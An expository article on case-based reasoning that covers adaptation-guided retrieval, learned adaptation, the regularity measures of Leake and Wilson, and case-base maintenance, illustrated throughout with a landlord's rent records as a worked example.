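In a worked example for the case-based system Déjà Vu, the new problem is to move a vehicle carrying a coil at two speeds. The only stored case moves an empty vehicle at one speed. One adaptation specialist can add the faster movement, but a faster vehicle uses more power and may run out of it on the way. Another can add the load, but the height of the carrying platform has to suit the diameter of the coil, or the vehicle may hit an overhead obstacle. Déjà Vu detects both conflicts during retrieval and identifies strategies that would fix them.

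Smyth and Keane compared their method, adaptation-guided retrieval, with a standard measure that scores two features by how close they are in the system's concept hierarchy. They first tried 45 problems on a case base of 45 cases, all from one mill layout. Adaptation-guided retrieval always picked the case that was easiest to adapt, and the standard measure picked it 70 per cent of the time. With 120 cases from eight layouts, adaptation-guided retrieval still always picked the easiest case, but the standard measure did so 12 per cent of the time. The standard measure gave higher scores to cases from the same layout as the new problem because they mentioned exactly the same equipment, but cases from other layouts were often easier to adapt. In a further test with 100 cases, solving a problem took an average of 2.07 seconds with adaptation-guided retrieval and 6.22 seconds with the standard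 measure.

The perfect scores are not very surprising, because the goal was to find the case that Déjà Vu could adapt most easily, and only the method that achieved them had access to Déjà Vu's adaptation knowledge. Smyth and Keane accept that better weights would improve the standard measure, but argue that choosing them would bring in the same knowledge by trial and error. The drop from 70 to 12 per cent is more informative, because it shows that surface similarity can be a very poor guide to adaptability even when the right solutions have not changed.

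The method has some advantages when a system's abilities or problems change. If a programmer adds a specialist, retrieval takes it into account immediately, whereas a fixed similarity measure might still rank cases too low after they have become easy to adapt. Retrieval can also return no case if the specialists cannot cover the new problem. But the ranking depends on accurate adaptation knowledge. If the mill installed new motors and the old speed conversion stopped working, Déjà Vu would still rank one-speed cases as easy to convert.

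### Learning adaptations from pairs of cases

Programmers wrote Déjà Vu's specialists by hand, but the case difference heuristic, which Hanney and Keane proposed in the mid-1990s, gets adaptation knowledge from the case base itself. It takes two cases and attributes the difference between their solutions to the difference between their problems. The traditional version stores each pair of differences as a rule (Ye, 2022, *Robust Adaptation, Machine Learning Driven Adaptation, and Their Implications in Case-Based Reasoning*). When a new problem differs from the retrieved case, the system finds the rule with the most similar problem difference and makes the corresponding change to the old solution.

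The landlord's flats of 60 and 80 square metres differ in rent by 400, or 20 per extra square metre. Adapting the 80-square-metre case to 150 square metres at this rate gives 3,000, the same as scaling by floor area. But suppose large flats rent for only 16 per square metre, so the right rent is 2,400. The adapted answer is then 600 too high, while copying the old rent of 1,600 would be 800 too low.

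Adaptation helps in this case, but in a slightly different market it would do worse than copying. If the right rent were 15 per square metre, or 2,250, the adapted answer would be wrong by 750 and the copied one by only 650. The landlord cannot see this from his records, because every pair of flats on file yields exactly 20 per square metre. That agreement is evidence about flats between 40 and 80 square metres, a range of 40, but he has applied it across a gap of 70.

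Even the decision to learn a rate is an assumption. If the landlord instead applied the closest stored difference unchanged, he would use the pair of 40 and 80 square metres, whose rents differ by 800, and get 2,400 for the new flat. That happens to be right if the rent is 16 per square metre, but it is 600 too low if the rate of 20 still holds. He can't tell from the records which method is better, because no pair on file differs by more than 40 square metres.

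Adaptation lets a system apply its cases to less similar problems, but it needs regularity among differences, meaning that the same difference between two problems changes their solutions in about the same way wherever it occurs. This can fail when, for example, an extra 20 square metres might be worth much more to a family in a small flat than to one that already has 130 square metres.

A given difference in floor area also has to correspond to the same difference in rent over time. Suppose rents rise to 25 per square metre and the landlord records a new 80-square-metre flat at 2,000. If he pairs it with the old 60-square-metre flat at 1,200, the heuristic attributes the whole difference of 800 to floor area and gives a rate of 40 per square metre. It then predicts a rent of 4,800 for 150 square metres, when the correct rent is 3,750. Using only old records would give 3,000, a smaller error.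 A new case can make the adaptation rule worse if the system pairs it with an outdated one.

Ye also tried to cover large differences between cases with a chain of smaller adaptations. Because errors can build up along the chain, the method sometimes returns to a real stored case near the path and continues from there. Some adaptation rules made results worse, and in one test, deleting the least reliable fifth of the rules reduced the average error from 0.372 to 0.268. The landlord could try to get from 80 to 150 square metres in small steps, but he has no stored flat along the way that he could use to correct the accumulated errors.

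### Neural networks that learn differences

Ye's main version of the case difference heuristic replaces the rules with a neural network, which predicts the difference between two solutions from the difference between their problems. The network also takes the description of the retrieved problem as input, so it can learn that the same difference affects the solution more for some problems than for others. It trains on pairs of stored cases, with one nearest-neighbour pair and ten random pairs for each case.

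To simulate unfamiliar problems, Ye removed the 40 per cent of training cases closest to each test problem and retrained every method. The table gives the error rates, in per cent, on five sets of numerical data when the case-based systems retrieved the nearest case by ordinary distance. The last column is for a similar network that predicts the solution from the problem alone.

| Data set | Copy the nearest case | Adapt it with rules | Adapt it with a network | Predict directly with a network |
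|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 17.99 | 23.85 | 12.02 | 9.34 |
| Car | 8.48 | 8.87 | 4.31 | 5.00 |
| Student performance | 23.30 | 27.00 | 24.33 | 16.42 |
| Yacht | 16.72 | 26.96 | 10.50 | 10.50 |
| Energy efficiency | 25.83 | 22.29 | 14.88 | 17.96 |

Adapting with a network gave a lower error than copying on four of the five data sets, while adapting with rules gave a higher error on four. On the airfoil data, the rules had reduced the error from 6.94 to 5.80 per cent when the close cases were available, so the same way of learning rules lowered the error near known cases and increased it further away. But the network that adapted cases had no clear advantage over the network that did not use cases, since each did better on two sets and they tied on the yacht data.

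These comparisons are only suggestive. Ye tested just 50 problems per data set in this setting, because every problem required retraining all the methods, and the results varied so much that almost none of the differences were statistically significant. The test is also easier in one respect than pricing the 150-square-metre flat, because removing a problem's neighbours may still leave cases on several sides of the gap. Since the removed cases followed the same pattern as the rest, the test is closer to covariate shift than to concept drift.

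Ye also created artificial data in which the effect of a difference depends on where it occurs. One feature determines which feature to use in calculating the solution, and each range of its values has its own formula. These rules give an exact solution to every problem, but none of the methods came close to that accuracy. Ye expected case-based methods to beat the direct network when there were many local patterns, and was surprised that the direct network did relatively well. With seven features and no cases removed, copying the nearest case gave an error of about 32 per cent. Adapting that case with a network reduced the error to about 25 per cent, roughly the same as the direct network's error.

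Better retrieval can leave less for adaptation to do. Ye trained a Siamese network, which processes two problems through identical networks and compares the results, to predict how far apart their solutions are. Its similarity measure is therefore explicitly a prediction of usefulness. On the unfamiliar yacht problems, it reduced the error from copying the retrieved solution unchanged from 16.72 to 3.52 per cent. Adapting that solution then raised the error to 6.43 per cent, and adaptation also made the results worse on three of the other four data sets. Ye attributes this to training retrieval and adaptation separately. The adaptation network had learned mostly from random pairs of cases, and the differences within those pairs may be unlike the differences within the pairs that the new retrieval method produced.

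A possible remedy is to train retrieval and adaptation in alternation, so that each adjusts to the other. If retrieval is trained only to find cases that the adaptation network can handle, it may choose cases whose solutions are far from the right one. It could even retrieve the same case for every problem and leave adaptation to produce the whole answer. The answer might be accurate, but the retrieved case would no longer help to explain it to a user. Ye's method therefore penalises both the error of the retrieved solution and the error of the adapted one. Ye reports that alternating training generally reduced these problems and achieved good accuracy with cases that were similar to the new problem and needed limited adaptation.

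### When reuse becomes creative

Leake claims that reuse becomes more creative as problems become less familiar. This claim relies on a broader idea of adaptation than adding a learned difference to an old rent. In his account, a reasoner can be creative by retrieving an unexpected case, matching its parts to the new situation in an unusual way, or adapting it more freely.

*Combining Rules and Cases to Learn Case Adaptation* (Leake, 1995) illustrates the knowledge that adaptation requires. A planner retrieves an old response to a chemical spill in which city buses evacuated the victims, but the new city has no bus system. A general rule is to substitute something for whatever is unavailable, which applies to many problems but doesn't identify the substitute. The planner still needs to know what would count as transport, how to choose among the options, perhaps by how quickly each could evacuate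 people, and where in its memory to look. A specific rule that replaced city buses with school buses would be easier to apply but useful for little else.

Leake's program DIAL starts with general rules of this kind and stores each successful adaptation as a case. For example, if it adapts an American flood plan for use in Turkey by replacing the Red Cross with the Red Crescent, it can reuse that substitution when the same problem comes up again. In a preliminary test on five disaster stories, Leake and colleagues found that storing adaptations alone reduced memory operations more than storing response plans alone. This benefit depends on similar adaptation problems recurring, so Leake's second tenet applies to adaptations as well as to plans. When the adaptation problem is new too, DIAL has to return to its general rules and search.

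Free adaptation can also produce convincing mistakes. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues describe SWALE, a program that explains surprising events by adapting old explanations. It is named after a star racehorse that died unexpectedly after a major race. The death reminded students at Yale of the rock star Janis Joplin, who had died of a drug overdose. A racehorse was unlikely to have taken recreational drugs, but performance-enhancing drugs were a known part of racing, so the comparison led to the more plausible explanation that these had killed the horse. Later investigation did not support it.

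Somebody therefore has to check a creative solution, which may require domain knowledge that the system lacks. Leake describes using the case base instead, by retrieving cases similar to the new solution and seeing whether they succeeded. The landlord could try this with his rent of 3,000 for the 150-square-metre flat, but no flat in his records has rented for more than 1,600.

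## Measuring regularity: the definitions of 1999

A landlord needs to measure Leake's two tenets separately to know how far he can still trust his records. *When Experience Is Wrong* (Leake and Wilson, 1999) proposed a way to do this. Researchers already knew that case-based reasoning depends on both kinds of regularity, but as far as Leake and Wilson knew, nobody had defined either precisely. Wilson gives the full definitions in his dissertation.

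### Two kinds of distance

The definitions describe a program that receives a sequence of problems, Q = pᵢ, …, pⱼ. The numbering starts at an arbitrary i so that a later part of the program's history can be measured separately. The program begins with a case base Bᵢ and, after each problem, adds a case containing that problem and its correct solution. The case base Bₖ that it uses for problem pₖ therefore includes every earlier problem in the sequence.

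PDist(p, c), the problem distance, is the program's own score for how far a new problem p is from the problem in a stored case c. It is zero when the two problems are the same, and it has no upper limit. The program retrieves the case with the lowest score.

RDist(p, c), the real distance, measures how far the solution in case c is from a solution to problem p. The person evaluating the program chooses this measure to fit the purpose of retrieval, and the program doesn't have to contain it. An evaluator who cares about speed could use the time it takes to adapt c to p, and could find it by adapting every stored case and timing each attempt. Another might count a case as closer if the adaptations it needs are more reliable, or if the resulting plan takes fewer resources to carry out.

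For the landlord, PDist can be the difference in floor area. If he copies old rents without adapting them, RDist can be the difference between the rent on file and the right rent for the new flat.

### The formulas

For any problem p and case base B, each distance picks out a set of cases:

CCP(p, B) = {c in B : PDist(p, c) = min PDist(p, c′)}

RCC(p, B, ε) = {c in B : RDist(p, c) ≤ min RDist(p, c′) + ε}

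Both minimums run over all the cases c′ in B. CCP ("closest cases to problem") usually contains one case, or several if there is a tie. RCC ("real closest cases") contains the most useful case and any others that are almost as useful. The user sets how close in usefulness they must be by choosing a tolerance ε ≥ 0. When ε is zero, RCC contains only the most useful case, or several if they tie.

SimPrecision is the share of the retrieved cases that are also among the real closest ones:

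SimPrecision(p, B, ε) = |CCP(p, B) ∩ RCC(p, B, ε)| / |CCP(p, B)|

The vertical bars count the cases in a set, and ∩ keeps only the cases that belong to both sets. Suppose the landlord has his three original flats on file, plus the second 60-square-metre flat that let for 1,500. Someone asks about another flat of 60 square metres, and the right rent is 1,500. The two flats of that size tie as the most similar cases, so both are in CCP. With a tolerance of 100, RCC contains the flat that let for 1,500 and the 80-square-metre flat at 1,600. One of the two retrieved cases is in RCC, so SimPrecision is 1/2. Missing the 80-square-metre flat doesn't lower the score, because Wilson assumes that a program reasons from a single case and so doesn't need to find every good one.

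Problem-solution regularity is the average of SimPrecision over the sequence, where n = j − i + 1 is the number of problems:

ProbSolnReg(Q, Bᵢ, ε) = (1/n) Σ SimPrecision(pₖ, Bₖ, ε)

Problem-distribution regularity is the share of problems that have a stored case closer than some limit δ, which the user also chooses:

ProbDistReg(Q, Bᵢ, δ) = (1/n) × (number of problems pₖ with min PDist(pₖ, c) < δ)

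Here the minimum runs over the cases c in Bₖ. Both measures lie between 0 and 1. ProbSolnReg depends on PDist, RDist, the cases and the problems, whereas ProbDistReg does not involve solutions.

Smyth and Keane's tests of Déjà Vu can be described in these terms. Their standard similarity measure scored 70 and 12 per cent. Leaving ties aside, these scores are values of ProbSolnReg for a fixed case base, with ε set to zero and adaptation effort as RDist. Wilson warns that such values are comparable between systems only if both use the same RDist. Better adaptation rules change the effort required, so a higher score for one system need not mean better performance.

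### Four situations on the landlord's street

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the landlord has only his three original flats on file, adds no new ones, and copies the nearest rent without adapting it. The tolerance ε is 100 and the distance limit δ is 10 square metres.

| Situation | Inquiries (m²) | Right rents | Errors from copying | ProbSolnReg | ProbDistReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar flats at 20 per m² | 42; 58; 63; 79 | 840; 1,160; 1,260; 1,580 | 40; 40; 60; 20 | 1 | 1 |
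| Mostly large flats, which rent at 16 per m² | 62; 110; 120; 130 | 1,240; 1,760; 1,920; 2,080 | 40; 160; 320; 480 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Familiar flats after rents double | 42; 58; 63; 79 | 1,680; 2,320; 2,520; 3,160 | 880; 1,120; 1,320; 1,560 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Familiar flats after a 10% rise | 42; 58; 63; 79 | 924; 1,276; 1,386; 1,738 | 124; 76; 186; 138 | 1 | 1 |

When the flats are familiar and rents haven't changed, every inquiry is about a flat within 3 square metres of one on file, and the rent of the flat on file is the best available guide.

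When large flats start to arrive, the landlord's 80-square-metre flat is the nearest case for all three. It is also the most useful case he has, because its rent is the highest on file. Retrieval could not do better, so ProbSolnReg stays at 1 even though one of the copied rents is 480 too low. ProbDistReg falls to 1/4 because only the 62-square-metre flat has a case within 10 square metres.

If rents double, the inquiries are as familiar as before, so ProbDistReg stays at 1. But the right rent for 42 square metres is now 1,680. The search retrieves the flat nearest in size, which let for 800, even though the 80-square-metre flat let for 1,600 and would have been a better guide. The search makes the same mistake for 58 and 63 square metres. For 79 square metres it retrieves the 80-square-metre flat, which counts as a success because no other old rent is closer to the right one, although the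 error is the largest of the four.

The fall to 1/4 is a justified warning, but part of it comes from a coincidence. The old rent of the 80-square-metre flat suits the inquiry about 42 square metres only because the new flat is about half the size and rents have doubled. Wilson describes a similar coincidence in a program that estimates the price of a bunch of carrots from the price of last week's bunch. If the estimate is wrong and a light bulb on file happens to cost the right amount, the program shouldn't conclude that carrots resemble light bulbs. Likewise, the landlord should correct his old rents rather than change the similarity measure so that small flats match large ones.

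### When both measures miss a change

After a 10 per cent rise, the average error grows from 40 to 131, but both measures stay at 1. For each inquiry, the nearest flat on file is still the landlord's best guide. Setting the tolerance to zero would make no difference.

This happens because RCC compares each case with the best case on file rather than with the right answer. ProbSolnReg measures whether the program retrieved the best case available, or one nearly as good, but not whether that case is good enough. This is an inference from the definitions that Wilson does not draw. He writes that the program will retrieve cases whose solutions are close to the actual ones when the case base contains similar problems and problem-solution regularity is sufficient. The landlord's records satisfy both conditions as far as the formulas can measure them, yet three of his four errors exceed the tolerance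 of 100.

A larger rise in rents eventually lowers ProbSolnReg, but in jumps. The measure is still 1 after a rise of 15 per cent. Slightly above that, the 80-square-metre flat becomes a clearly better guide to the 63-square-metre inquiry than the nearest flat, and the measure drops to 3/4. Above 25 per cent it drops to 1/4 and stays there however high rents go, because the 79-square-metre inquiry always retrieves the flat with the highest rent on file.

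Adaptation can hide the change completely. Suppose the landlord scales each old rent by floor area, and RDist measures the error that remains. His three flats all let at 20 per square metre, so all three cases produce the same estimate for any inquiry. If rents double, each estimate is half what it should be. Because the errors are equal, every case ties for best and ProbSolnReg is 1.

The landlord therefore also has to record the errors themselves, and their direction is useful too. Before the 10 per cent rise, two of his copied rents were too low and two too high, so the errors largely cancelled out. After it, all four were too low. In an experiment with college tuition fees, Wilson triggered corrections by adding up percentage errors over time. He describes these corrections as a response to falling problem-solution regularity, which suggests that he sometimes used the term more loosely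 than in his formula.

### What a program can calculate while it is running

A program can calculate ProbDistReg as it runs. Every search already computes the distance to the nearest case, so the program only has to compare that distance with δ and keep a count. This doesn't require checking whether any of its answers were right.

ProbSolnReg can be calculated only once the right solution is known, because RDist depends on it. Wilson points out that if a program could easily calculate at retrieval time which case was really closest, it would retrieve that case. Once the landlord knows the right rent for a new flat, he can quickly compare it with every rent on file. A planner that defines RDist as adaptation time has much more to do, since it may have to adapt every case in its case base to a problem it has already solved. Wilson suggests doing this work offline, when heavy processing is acceptable.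 Some programs can estimate the answer by searching again with the finished solution, as ROBBIE did, but the carrots and the light bulb show why this is risky when the solution is a single number.

Both measures assume that the program learns the correct solution to every problem, even those it got wrong. The landlord can't easily meet this assumption, because nothing tells him when a rent is too low. If he records the rent he charged as the correct one, the case he copied it from is at a real distance of zero, so ProbSolnReg is 1 whatever the market does. ProbDistReg is affected less, because it uses only the descriptions of the problems.

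Feedback may also be missing more often for some kinds of cases than for others. If the landlord counts only the inquiries for which he later learned the right rent, he will measure regularity mostly on the flats he overpriced.

### The order of problems and the choice of thresholds

The case base in the table never changes, but in Wilson's definitions it grows after every problem, so the order of the problems can affect the result.

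Suppose rents have doubled and the landlord now stores the correct rent after each inquiry. ProbSolnReg is 0 if the four inquiries arrive from smallest to largest, and 1/4 if they arrive from largest to smallest. The difference comes from the largest flat, which is 79 square metres and should rent for 3,160. When that inquiry comes first, the old 80-square-metre flat at 1,600 is the best guide on file, and the search retrieves it. When it comes last, the landlord has already stored a 63-square-metre flat at 2,520, which is a better guide, but the search still retrieves the old flat because it is closer in size.

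The errors from copying are the same in both orders, and the same as when he stored nothing. Adding correct cases can therefore lower ProbSolnReg without making any answer worse, because the case base now contains better cases that the search does not retrieve. A fall in the measure does not necessarily mean that performance has declined.

The order matters for ProbDistReg too. For the inquiries about 62, 110, 120 and 130 square metres, raising the distance limit from 10 to 15 leaves ProbDistReg at 1/4 if the case base is fixed. If the landlord stores each flat in turn, it rises to 3/4, because the inquiries about 120 and 130 square metres each arrive just after a flat 10 square metres smaller has been stored. If the 130-square-metre inquiry comes before the 120-square-metre one, it is 20 square metres from the nearest case and doesn't count, so ProbDistReg is 1/2.

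Wilson intended the measures to depend on the actual sequence of problems. Researchers who evaluate case-based programs usually generate random problems spread evenly over the range, and those who model the coverage of a case base make a similar assumption. Wilson accepts that this gives a useful overall view but notes that the order in which cases arrive can strongly affect a program's performance. A landlord whose inquiries nearly all concern small flats gains little from knowing how well he would do on an even mix of small and large ones.

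The thresholds are also a matter of judgement. With the original limit of 10, storing the large flats in ascending order would leave ProbDistReg at 1/4, because each is exactly 10 square metres from the previous one and the definition requires a smaller distance. At a limit of 60, the measure would be 1 even with the fixed case base, although every copied rent would have the same error as before. Similarly, because the old rents are 400 apart, raising the tolerance ε from 100 to 400 when rents double raises ProbSolnReg from 1/4 to 3/4.

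Wilson lets the user set the distance limit because a usable case may still be too distant to give a good answer. In some fields a program has reliable knowledge for small adaptations but not for large ones, and the effort available for adaptation may vary. The landlord could reasonably choose a limit of 60 if he had checked that scaling by floor area gave good rents across a gap that large. Without that check, a high value of ProbDistReg mostly reflects his untested assumption that cases within the limit are close enough.

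### What a fall may signal

Wilson lists two possible causes of a fall in ProbSolnReg. The similarity measure may leave out something that has become important, such as the direction of old routes in the delivery driver's district of one-way streets. Or the environment may have changed so that old solutions need adjusting, as when road closures block routes that used to work.

A fall in ProbSolnReg isn't a reliable sign of concept drift, because covariate shift can also cause one, as in the example of the one-way streets. If a route planner's similarity measure ignores direction, the new journeys may seem close to old ones, and ProbDistReg can stay high. Without knowing what the program ignored, nobody could tell from the two numbers whether the roads or the journeys had changed.

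A fall in ProbDistReg may mean that the program needs more cases of the kind it now encounters. Wilson adds that it may also mean the program's adaptation knowledge is inadequate. The formula does not include adaptation directly, but better adaptation would let the program use more distant cases, which would justify raising the formula's distance limit.

A high value can also be informative if it is concentrated in one part of the case base. Wilson calls such a part a hot spot and suggests reorganising the case base to make those cases quicker to reach. Demand is often uneven. The games company Broderbund adopted a case-based system called GizmoTapper largely to help its support desk with the rush of questions soon after Christmas. Wilson also examined visits to Indiana University's web pages between January 1998 and February 1999, and found that visits to the department's academic information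 pages were heavy in autumn, lighter in spring and rare in summer, while visits to one discussion forum had no apparent pattern. A program with seasonal demand could have a low ProbDistReg every September and recover without any permanent change in its environment.

The history of a measure is therefore more useful than a single value. If ProbDistReg is low but rising, the program may still be acquiring the cases it needs, and nobody has to intervene. If it is low and steady, or falling, somebody should look for more cases. After adding a large batch, they should watch the measure for a while, rather than rely on its value for the next problem, before deciding whether to add another.

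Wilson goes further and argues that a fall from an acceptable level must come from a change in the problems or in the environment. This seems too strong. The landlord's ProbSolnReg was lower when he stored new rents than when he stored none, even though the inquiries and the market were the same. A growing case base can contribute to a fall, so anyone looking for the cause should also check what the program has recently stored.

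### Measuring agreement among stored cases

Later researchers developed measures that don't require a sequence of new problems. In 2007, *From Anomaly Reports to Cases*, by Massie, Wiratunga and colleagues, described a system that retrieves fault reports for the European Space Agency. The problem in each case is a written account of a fault, and the solution is an account of how staff resolved it. An expert had judged the reports retrieved for five test cases, but the researchers could not ask for new judgements every time they changed the design.

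Their measure, case alignment, treats each stored case in turn as a new problem t. It finds the cases with the most similar problems and checks how similar their solutions are to t's own. For a neighbouring case c with solution s, the alignment is

Align(t, c) = 1 − (D(t, s) − Dmin) / (Dmax − Dmin)

where D(t, s) is the distance between the two solutions, and Dmin and Dmax are the distances from t's solution to the nearest and furthest solutions in the case base. A neighbour with the nearest solution scores 1, and a neighbour with the furthest scores 0. The alignment of t as a whole is the weighted average of its neighbours' scores:

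CaseAlign(t) = Σ (1 − D(t, p)) × Align(t, c) / Σ (1 − D(t, p))

Here D(t, p) is the distance between t's problem and the neighbour's problem, on a scale from 0 to 1, so closer neighbours count for more.

The landlord's four records can illustrate this, with the 60-square-metre flat that let for 1,500 as t. Dividing differences in floor area by 40 puts them on the required scale, so the other 60-square-metre flat has a weight of 1, and the flats of 40 and 80 square metres each have a weight of 0.5. Their rents differ from 1,500 by 300, 700 and 100 respectively, which gives alignments of 0.67, 0 and 1 and a weighted average of 0.58. In ProbSolnReg, a case counts fully or not at all, depending on whether it falls within the tolerance, whereas alignment allows partial credit and needs no tolerance. Alignment requires a choice of how many neighbours to include, and Massie and colleagues chose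 five.

The researchers used the measure to compare five ways of turning 960 reports into lists of features. Two methods represented each report only by selected key words, and both had an average alignment of 0.646. A third also used words similar to the key words and reached 0.662. The other two added rules for inferring a missing key word from words that tend to occur with it, and scored 0.810 and 0.836. The researchers chose the method with the highest score.

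The comparison is not quite independent of the methods it compares, because each method also determines how the system represents the accounts of how faults were resolved. Changing the method therefore changes the distances between solutions as well as between problems. The expert's earlier judgements covered only one of the five designs. A system with an alignment of 0.836 plausibly retrieves more useful reports than one with 0.646, but the scores alone do not establish this.

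A related measure, Lamontagne's case cohesion, finds the cases with similar problems and the cases with similar solutions to each case, and measures how far the two sets overlap. Massie and colleagues object that it is unclear how to choose the similarity thresholds that determine the size of each set. The landlord's original three flats show how much this choice can matter. For the 60-square-metre flat, a search for flats within 20 square metres finds both of the others. A search for rents within 300 finds neither, so there is no overlap, but a search within 400 finds both, so the overlap is complete. ProbSolnReg also compares two sets, but it avoids an empty result because it measures its tolerance from the best case on file.

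Premraj (2006), in *Meta-data to Enhance Case-Based Prediction*, took the idea of problem-solution regularity from Leake and Wilson and measured it over a whole case base. He treated a case base as regular to the degree that distances between its problems are proportional to distances between their solutions. This is stricter than Leake and Wilson's definition, which concerns only whether the closest problem leads to one of the most useful solutions.

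Premraj used Mantel's randomisation test, which compares two sets of distances between the same items. It calculates the correlation between them, then repeatedly shuffles the items in one set to find how often chance alone would produce a correlation as high. The landlord's three original flats differ by 20, 20 and 40 square metres and by 400, 400 and 800 in rent, so the correlation is 1. But three flats can be arranged in only six ways, and two of them give that result, so it would arise by chance a third of the time. Premraj applied the test to three collections of data on past software projects and found it very effective for measuring overall regularity. He also recorded how well individual cases had predicted others, and let his system skip an unreliable case in favour of a more distant one with a better record. He reports that this improved predictions on all three collections.

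Alignment, cohesion and Mantel's test can all be useful before a system has received any new problems, but they assume that stored cases represent future ones, as Massie and colleagues acknowledge. If rents double and the landlord adds nothing to his records, none of these measures will change, because his old rents are still consistent with one another. The measures can reflect the change only when he stores new rents beside the old ones. If he adds a single flat of 63 square metres at 2,520 to the original three, the correlation between differences in size and differences in rent falls from 1 to about −0.22. The drop clearly shows that the records conflict, but not which of the four rents is out of date.

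## Correcting and deleting outdated cases

The landlord can find out that his records conflict by measuring regularity, but he still has to decide whether to delete records, correct them or collect newer ones. These are all forms of case-base maintenance, which means adding, correcting, deleting or reorganising cases to keep a system useful.

### Why case bases needed upkeep

By the late 1990s some case bases were very large. *Maintaining Case-Based Reasoners* (Wilson and Leake, 2001) mentions sizes from thousands to millions of cases. Each new case may save some adaptation, but it also makes every search a little longer, and past a certain point the extra searching takes more time than the case saves. Researchers call this the utility problem. Smaller case bases also had problems, especially when people at several sites contributed cases and recorded them inconsistently.

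Change was a separate worry, and Talebzadeh and colleagues (1995), cited by Wilson, gave it as their reason for rejecting case-based reasoning for some tasks.

Much of the early research on maintaining case bases was about limiting their size. This shortens the search but can leave every stale case in place. Correcting stale cases is a separate task that does not shorten the search.

### Deleting cases without losing coverage

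The simplest way to limit a case base is to delete a random case whenever it is full. A more careful policy, which Steven Minton proposed in 1990, deletes the items with the lowest utility:

utility = frequency of use × average saving − cost of matching

Both policies suited programs that could solve any problem from first principles and kept old solutions only to save time. Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, pointed out that a pure case-based program cannot solve problems from first principles, so deleting the wrong case may leave it permanently unable to solve a whole class of problems. They wanted a policy that protected the program's competence, the range of problems it can solve.

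Their policy works out two sets for each case c in the case base C:

Coverage(c) = {c′ in C : the system can adapt c to solve the problem in c′}

Reachable(c) = {c′ in C : the system can adapt c′ to solve the problem in c}

Suppose the landlord now has six flats on file, of 40, 60, 68, 76, 100 and 100 square metres, and trusts scaling by floor area only between flats that differ by at most 10 square metres. Smyth and Keane's four categories then apply as follows.

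| Category | What it means | The landlord's flats |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | No other case can solve this problem | 40 |
| Auxiliary | Another case covers everything this one covers, and more | 60 and 76 |
| Spanning | The case links areas that other cases cover separately | 68 |
| Support | The case belongs to a group with identical coverage | Both flats of 100 |

Smyth and Keane's policy, footprint deletion, removes auxiliary cases first, then support cases, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases last. If the landlord has room for three records, he drops the flats of 60 and 76 square metres and one of the two large ones. He can still solve all six problems with the remaining records, which are for flats of 40, 68 and 100 square metres. A second version of the policy uses Minton's formula to choose among cases that matter equally for competence.

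Smyth and Keane tested the policies on a program that valued houses. It started with 50 cases, could store up to 75, and worked through 160 problems, adding cases as it went. Both versions of footprint deletion kept competence at 100 per cent. Random deletion reduced it to 86 per cent, and Minton's formula, which was not meant to protect competence, reduced it to 80 per cent.

Barry Smyth and Elizabeth McKenna later replaced the four categories with a number, relative coverage:

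RelativeCoverage(c) = Σ 1 / |Reachable(c′)|

The sum runs over every case c′ that c covers. Each covered problem is worth one point, split equally among the cases that can solve it. The landlord's 68-square-metre flat covers three problems, which two, three and two cases can solve, so it scores 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2, or about 1.33. The 40-square-metre flat and the two large ones score 1 each, and the flats of 60 and 76 square metres score about 0.83 each. Smyth and McKenna's method goes through the cases from highest score to lowest and keeps a case only if none of those already kept can solve it. The landlord keeps the same three flats as before.

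Other researchers varied the procedure. *Remembering to Add* builds a small case base by adding cases instead of deleting them from a large one. *Flexible Feature Deletion* removes parts of cases, and its experiments support this when cases vary in size and have compressible contents.

### What deletion assumes about future problems

Both coverage models count only problems already in the case base. *An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model* explains that nobody can list every problem that might come up, so the model uses the case base as a sample of them. Smyth and Keane acknowledge that their policies will become less effective if the case base does not approximate the problems the system will meet.

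With six records, the landlord could price any flat between 30 and 86 square metres. After deleting three, he can no longer price an 84-square-metre flat, because the closest one left in his records, at 68 square metres, is too small to compare. The coverage model showed no loss when he deleted the 76-square-metre flat, because none of his recorded problems depended on it alone. If tenants start asking for slightly larger flats, he will need that record.

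Smyth and Keane's experiment could not reveal this weakness because it did not test covariate shift. The initial 50 cases could solve all 160 test problems before any learning took place, so no test problem fell outside the program's starting range. The experiment is good evidence that footprint deletion protects competence while problems stay within that range.

Wilson writes that Smyth and McKenna defend the assumption by arguing that everyone in the field makes it, at least implicitly, because a system whose cases didn't represent its problems could not do its job. That is a fair argument about a system that works well today, but the decision to delete a case depends on what the system will need later. Even a case base that represented last year's problems perfectly can be a poor guide to next year's.

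Wilson and Leake add that losing competence is sometimes acceptable. If current problems fall in one small area and speed matters now, a system could delete cases from other areas and relearn them when it needs them. Relearning requires some other way to get the right answer. The landlord could ask an agent for a valuation, but Smyth and Keane designed their policy for systems with no such source.

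Coverage is also a poor guide to which cases are stale. Suppose the landlord has an old 60-square-metre flat at 1,200 and a new one at 1,500. If he judges adaptability by floor area alone, the two have the same coverage, and the policy has no reason to keep the newer one over the older. If he also requires the adapted rent to be right, neither record can solve the other's problem. With no other flats of similar size on file, both become pivotal, and the outdated record gets the strongest protection the policy offers. This follows from the definitions, and is supported by a related result. *Competence Driven Case-Base Mining* reports that Smyth and Keane's policy is sensitive to noisy cases. An erroneous case, like a stale one, can look valuable because its solution differs from those of its neighbours.

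### Correcting old cases as the system retrieves them

A stale case may still contain useful information. The landlord's old rents correctly show how much more a large flat costs than a small one, even if all of them are now too low. In *Categorizing Case-Base Maintenance* (1998), Leake and Wilson took first steps towards a method that detects a general pattern of error and corrects cases "lazily", only when the system next retrieves them.

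Wilson's dissertation describes a version for numerical predictions:

1. After each problem, the system records the percentage error between the retrieved solution and the right one.
2. It adds these errors together, so that random errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out.
3. If the total passes a threshold and stays beyond it for a set time, the system fits a straight line to the errors.
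4. It installs a rule that uses the line to forecast this year's error and adjusts each retrieved case accordingly.

Suppose the landlord's old rents turn out to be too low by 2, 4, 6 and 8 per cent in four successive years, so that the running total of the errors is 2, 6, 12 and then 20. If he waits until the total has been above 10 for two years, he fits a line to the yearly errors after the fourth year. The line rises by 2 points a year and gives a forecast error of 10 per cent for the fifth, so he raises a retrieved rent of 1,200 to 1,320. If the rents had instead been 3 per cent too low, 4 too high, 2 too low and 1 too high, the total would have returned to zero and he would have made no correction.

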